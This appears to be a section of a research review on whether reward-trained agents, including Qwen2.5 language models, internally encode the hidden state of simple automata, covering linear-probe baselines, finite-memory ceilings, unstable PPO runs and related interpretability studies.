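The agents in Allchin's main experiments are small networks that start from random weights. Agents that handle support procedures or software calls are often language models pretrained on a great deal of text before any reward training. In an appendix, Allchin repeats the test on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models from 2024. Allchin presents this as a feasibility check, and the preprint's main claims don't depend on it.

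### An automaton behind a text interface

The language-model agent interacts with the automaton through text. Each step appears as a message to or from a software tool, with arbitrary words in place of the symbols so that the model can't recognize a familiar counter. The prompt leaves out the transition rule. On its own steps, the agent chooses a symbol by replying with a single token (a word or piece of a word).

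The agent is not allowed to write out any reasoning. If it were, it might keep the running remainder in its text, and a probe of its activations could miss a state that the agent was in fact tracking. The restriction makes the probe easier to interpret, but ordinary language-model agents can write out their reasoning, so the results concern only what the model tracks internally.

The probe is again a linear classifier. It reads the residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer takes in and adds to, at the point where the agent chooses its symbol. A separate set of validation episodes determines which layer it reads. The automaton is unchanged, so backward induction still gives the best achievable return.

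### Why chance is the wrong baseline

A probe can find part of the state before any reward training. On eight-step episodes of mod_5, a probe on the 3-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.20 for guessing. It reached 0.75 on parity, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and 0.87 on an eight-step version of mod_7, compared with 0.14.

One mod_7 agent finished reward training with a probe accuracy of 0.57, four times chance but well below the 0.87 it began with. A comparison with chance would credit reward training with information the model already had. Allchin concludes that a pretrained model's probe score has to be compared with its score before reward training.

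The untouched model has not learned the transition rule, so its high scores may come from the probe learning the rule. There are only 510 binary strings of one to eight symbols. If the model's activations distinguish most of them, the probe can learn the remainder for each string and apply it when the same strings appear in the test episodes. With 24 steps there are nearly 17 million strings, and the probe's score on mod_5 falls to only 0.09 above chance on the 3B model and 0.14 above chance on the 7B model.

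The selectivity control gives some evidence against pure memorization. On mod_5 agents after reward training, the probe scored 0.26 to 0.59 higher on the true states than on the control labels. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the control labels were to memorize.

Other work finds state information in language models without reward training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave off-the-shelf language models symbols from hidden Markov models, random processes in which an unseen state affects which symbol comes next. Linear probes predicted the belief state (the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far) better than they predicted shuffled or random beliefs. The probes were trained on a random fifth of the positions, so about 36% of the test positions had an immediate neighbor in the training data. This could inflate the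 score, and the shuffled control would not reveal it.

The untrained baseline can also change with the wording and details of the task. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) showed a frozen Qwen2.5-7B a record of interventions on a system and asked a yes-or-no question about a direct effect or its delay. A linear read-out of the last layer had a balanced accuracy of 0.958 on the original kind of record, 0.847 after renaming, and 0.583, not far above chance, when the delays changed. A baseline is therefore useful only if it comes from the same task in the same format. Neither study trained the language model on reward, so neither could find a perception gap.

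### Training on state labels

As a counterpart to the capacity test, Allchin trained Qwen2.5 models to predict the automaton's state. The training used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Recovery here is the share of the possible improvement over chance that a model achieved, measured in balanced accuracy. The table gives the range of recovery across models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

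| Task | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 0.66–0.90 | 0.30–0.54 | 0.23–0.64 |
| mod_3 | 0.48–0.60 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.23–0.25 |
| mod_5 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.21–0.34 | 0.17–0.19 |
| mod_7 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.13–0.17 |

On the counters with three or more states, recovery falls from 0.48–0.62 at 8 steps to 0.13–0.25 at 24. Larger models do no better. At 24 steps, the 14B model is within 0.04 of the 1.5B model on each of these counters. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the parity runs were too unstable to compare model sizes.

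These figures are lower bounds on what the models could represent, because a poor run may only mean that the training was inadequate, and two results suggest that it was. On eight-step mod_5, the untouched 3B model's balanced accuracy of 0.61 corresponds to a recovery of 0.51, and training on the labels raised recovery only to 0.53. On mod_7, the untouched model's balanced accuracy of 0.87 corresponds to a recovery of about 0.85, well above the 0.49 in the label-training experiment. The two sets of mod_7 episodes may not be comparable, because the agent controls 80% of the steps in the first. Still, 0.49 is very unlikely to be the limit of the architecture.

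A representational limit is also unlikely in theory at this length, because Liu and colleagues' construction needs about five layers to track a counter over 24 symbols, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. But the runs don't show that the models can learn the state, so the low recovery at 24 steps can't be classed as either a perception gap or a representational limit.

Reward training did not help on eight-step mod_5. A simple policy-gradient method made the agent worse, much as A2C failed on the small networks. PPO raised the return on workflow_api but not on mod_5, where Allchin ran it for 300 iterations with three seeds. Two runs ended at 0.53 of the best achievable return and one at 0.27, compared with 0.36 for random play. The probe's advantage over chance ended between 0.30 and 0.43, about the same as the 0.41 before training. The GRU agents trained for 6,000 updates, so a longer PPO run might have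 done better.

### What an agent can earn with a short memory

On some tasks, an agent that remembers only a few recent symbols can earn a high return. Allchin measures this with a finite-memory ceiling, $V_m$, the best return available to a policy that uses only the last $m$ symbols. An agent whose return stays above $V_m$ must be using more than the last $m$ symbols. Allchin's rule for selecting tasks doesn't include a comparison with low-memory play, but the ceiling provides one.

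For eight-step mod_7, with the agent in control of 80% of the steps, the ceilings are as follows.

| Policy | Share of the best achievable return |
|---|---|
| random play | 0.18 |
| last symbol only ($V_1$) | 0.71 |
| last two symbols ($V_2$) | 0.76 |
| last four symbols ($V_4$) | 0.96 |
| full state | 1.00 |

Remembering a few symbols works so well partly because the binary number 111 is seven. An agent at remainder 0 can stay there by picking 0. If the environment then draws a 1, the remainder becomes 1, and two more 1s bring it back to 0. An agent that remembers three symbols can distinguish 0, 1, 1, which needs another 1, from 1, 1, 1, which has already brought the remainder back to 0. An agent that remembers only two symbols sees 1, 1 in both cases.

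Even an agent with no memory can do fairly well here by always picking 0. Each symbol is then a 1 with probability 0.1, and the final number is divisible by 7 about 44% of the time. The best achievable rate is about 79%, so this policy achieves 56% of the optimum.

### Six runs on mod_7

Allchin used the ceilings to choose this task before any reward training, then trained the 3B model on it six times with PPO, using only the final reward. Every run spent time on a plateau between 0.47 and 0.68 of the optimum, below the one-symbol ceiling. Always picking 0 gives a return in the middle of that range, so the agents may have been doing little more than picking 0.

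Five of the six runs then rose to peaks between 0.95 and 1.05 (sampling noise accounts for values above 1). Four of these then fell to 0.13, below random play, and the fifth returned to the plateau. The sixth run never reached a peak.

In the last three runs, Allchin saved the trained add-on every 15 iterations and later probed some of the saved versions. The table gives the linear probe's balanced accuracy at the token where the agent chooses and at the end of the log of past symbols. Chance accuracy is between 0.14 and 0.20.

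| Run | Iteration | Phase | Return | Probe at the choice | Probe at the end of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 135 | plateau | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| A | 225 | collapsed | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| B | 105 | plateau | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| B | 240 | plateau | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| B | 285 | peak | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| B | 300 | collapsed | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| C | before training | base model | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
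| C | 135 | plateau | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| C | 195 | peak | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| C | 210 | peak | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| C | 225 | peak | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| C | 300 | plateau | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The probe could still recover much of the state from both collapsed versions, although their returns were far below those of random play. Allchin likens this to a planning gap. The evidence is thin, because just one run, B, had collapsed from a peak, and its accuracy at the point of choice was only 0.54.

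Both collapsed versions earned 0.06 of the optimum, the same as an agent that always picked 1 would earn, which suggests that they may have been doing this. Such an agent could still have activations that distinguish one string from another. Always picking 1 would also make the remainder easier to predict, since a string of 1s cycles through only the remainders 1, 3 and 0. A probe that relied on timing alone would predict only those three of the seven remainders, for a balanced accuracy of at most 0.43, so timing can't explain all of the observed accuracy.

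Allchin found no perception gap with high reward in the language-model experiments. Showing such a gap would require a return clearly above random play, a probe that performs at chance, and evidence that the model could represent the state. On tasks where the agents could earn reward, a probe could partly read the state both before and after training. On the longer tasks where a probe on the model was near chance before training, training on labels only partly recovered the state, and training on reward never raised the return.

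That conclusion depends on requiring the probe to be at chance. Two of the peak versions earned 0.86 and 0.87 of the optimum with probe accuracies of 0.46 and 0.48 at the point of choice. Their recovery is below 0.4, which would count as a perception gap under the rule for random automata. Both returns are below the four-symbol ceiling, so a short memory could account for them. However, these readings are too unstable to establish a gap, because run C's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.46 in 15 iterations, and a hidden-layer probe on the later version reached 0.63 at the end of the log.

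### Language models trained on states and rewards

The Rubik's Cube has a larger state, which the experimenter also knows exactly. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) trained language models to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 cubes. Some models learned only from solutions, while others also learned to predict the cube's state, either before learning from solutions or at the same time. The paper then trained the models on reward using GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem. A solution counted if it was at most three moves longer than the shortest one.

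Learning to predict the cube's state improved both the probe's accuracy and the success rate. Models with higher probe accuracy also tended to gain more from GRPO. Encoding the state may therefore help an agent learn from reward, but the correlation doesn't prove this because the models also differed in how they had trained. Nor does it show whether GRPO makes a model encode a cube state that it had not already learned to represent, which would have to be tested to diagnose a perception gap.

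For agents that operate websites, phones or code, experimenters rarely have an exact state to probe. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines methods that train such agents to predict their environment. It points out that success on these tasks depends on understanding, choice of action, exploration and recovery from errors. Researchers therefore can't tell from a higher success rate which of these improved, or whether the agent benefited from learning correct facts about its environment or from some other effect of the extra training. The grid-navigation study of GPT-OSS-20B has an exact state, but the prompt displays all of it.

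### Recurrent agents that learn values

A recurrent network can learn a good deal about hidden state from reward in tasks less demanding than the harder counters. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five kinds of recurrent network, including GRUs and LSTMs, to predict the return after each action. During training, they estimated how many bits of information the network's memory carried about the belief state (the mutual information between the two).

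The simplest environment is a T-shaped maze. The first observation shows whether the treasure is in the upper or lower arm, and the agent has to remember this until it reaches the junction. In a stochastic version, the agent sometimes moves in a random direction. In the Mountain Hike environments, the agent crosses rough terrain with only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in one version the direction it is facing is also hidden.

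Mutual information and return generally rose together. In the deterministic maze with a corridor of length 50, their correlation was 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return. Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. Information about the relevant variables increased during training, while information about the irrelevant ones decreased. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned to play optimally.

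However, a network can meet a minimum number of bits and still lack the one it needs. The length-50 maze has 102 non-terminal states, 51 positions for each of two treasure locations. If the agent visits them equally often, the state carries 6.67 bits of information. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the treasure's location would still have 5.67 bits, above the 5-bit minimum, and would pick the wrong arm half the time.

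Mutual information also counts information in any form, including stored observations that the network's final layer could not use. Lambrechts and colleagues know the exact state and the best possible return in the deterministic maze, but they did not train the same networks on state labels, so their results don't show whether the LSTM could have learned the state when it does badly there.

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) studies an even simpler learner as a model of how animals predict reward. The learner is a recurrent network trained only to estimate future reward from incomplete observations. It develops representations that resemble beliefs, although its training objective does not include computing them. The network chooses no actions, so it has no return to compare with an optimum, and the distinction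 between perception and planning gaps does not apply to it.

### The learning objective affects what agents encode

Agents that perform a task equally well can represent it differently. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same architecture up to their output layers on a maze with six left-or-right choices. One learned action values with DQN, and the other learned a policy with PPO. Both solved the maze.

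Halvagal and colleagues compared the activations for pairs of positions in a maze. In the DQN network, positions with equivalent roles in the maze's structure had similar activations. In the PPO network, similarity depended mainly on whether two positions had the same best action. A third algorithm, Deep SARSA, learns values as DQN does but gathers data as PPO does. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective affects representations more than the method of data collection does.

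All the reward-trained agents in Allchin's experiments use policy-gradient methods, so value learners might have perception gaps at a different rate. DQN-trained recurrent networks did encode parity in the study mentioned earlier, but under different task conditions. Halvagal and colleagues' results can't show whether value learners differ, because their agents see the whole maze and have no hidden state to track. Their measure also has a different purpose from a probe. Two positions can have very similar activations and still be easy for a linear classifier to tell apart.

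They also prompted Qwen2.5-72B to solve an abstract version of the maze. Its activations were similar for positions with the same best action, regardless of how the prompt described the maze. Structurally equivalent positions stood out in the activations when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, but not when it listed the connections.

### Atari agents and a supervised ceiling

The closest parallel to Allchin's comparison between a trained agent and its capacity comes from video games. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used the source code of 22 Atari games to find where each game stores its variables, such as the positions of the player and enemies. They trained linear probes to predict these variables from a network's features. The probes' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, reflects both how often their predictions are correct and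 how many of the true cases they find.

| Network | Mean F1 over 22 games |
|---|---|
| always guessing the most frequent value | 0.11 |
| PPO agent trained on reward | 0.27 |
| untrained network | 0.38 |
| network trained on the true variables | 0.78 |

The networks used the same base architecture, so the last row acts as a capacity test. The PPO features scored lower than the untrained network's on 20 games, tied on Asteroids and scored higher only on Tennis. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the PPO agent that collected the data earned no reward, the score was 0.07 after reward training and 0.68 without training. Reward training can apparently make state harder to read, as it did at some stages of the Qwen2.5 runs.

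The probe results for Pong may overstate the perception gap. The PPO agent that collected the data scored 21, the maximum, while the probe on PPO features had an F1 of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the supervised network. Each probe had to identify the exact value of a variable from 256 possibilities, so being off by one counted as an error. An agent may need only the approximate position of the ball relative to its paddle, and it doesn't need the score display.

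Most of these variables are visible on the screen, so the probes mainly test what the network extracts from an image, not what it remembers. The best achievable return is unknown for many of the games, so it is hard to judge how close an agent is to optimal play. Anand and colleagues call the PPO results preliminary and in need of testing with other policies and models.
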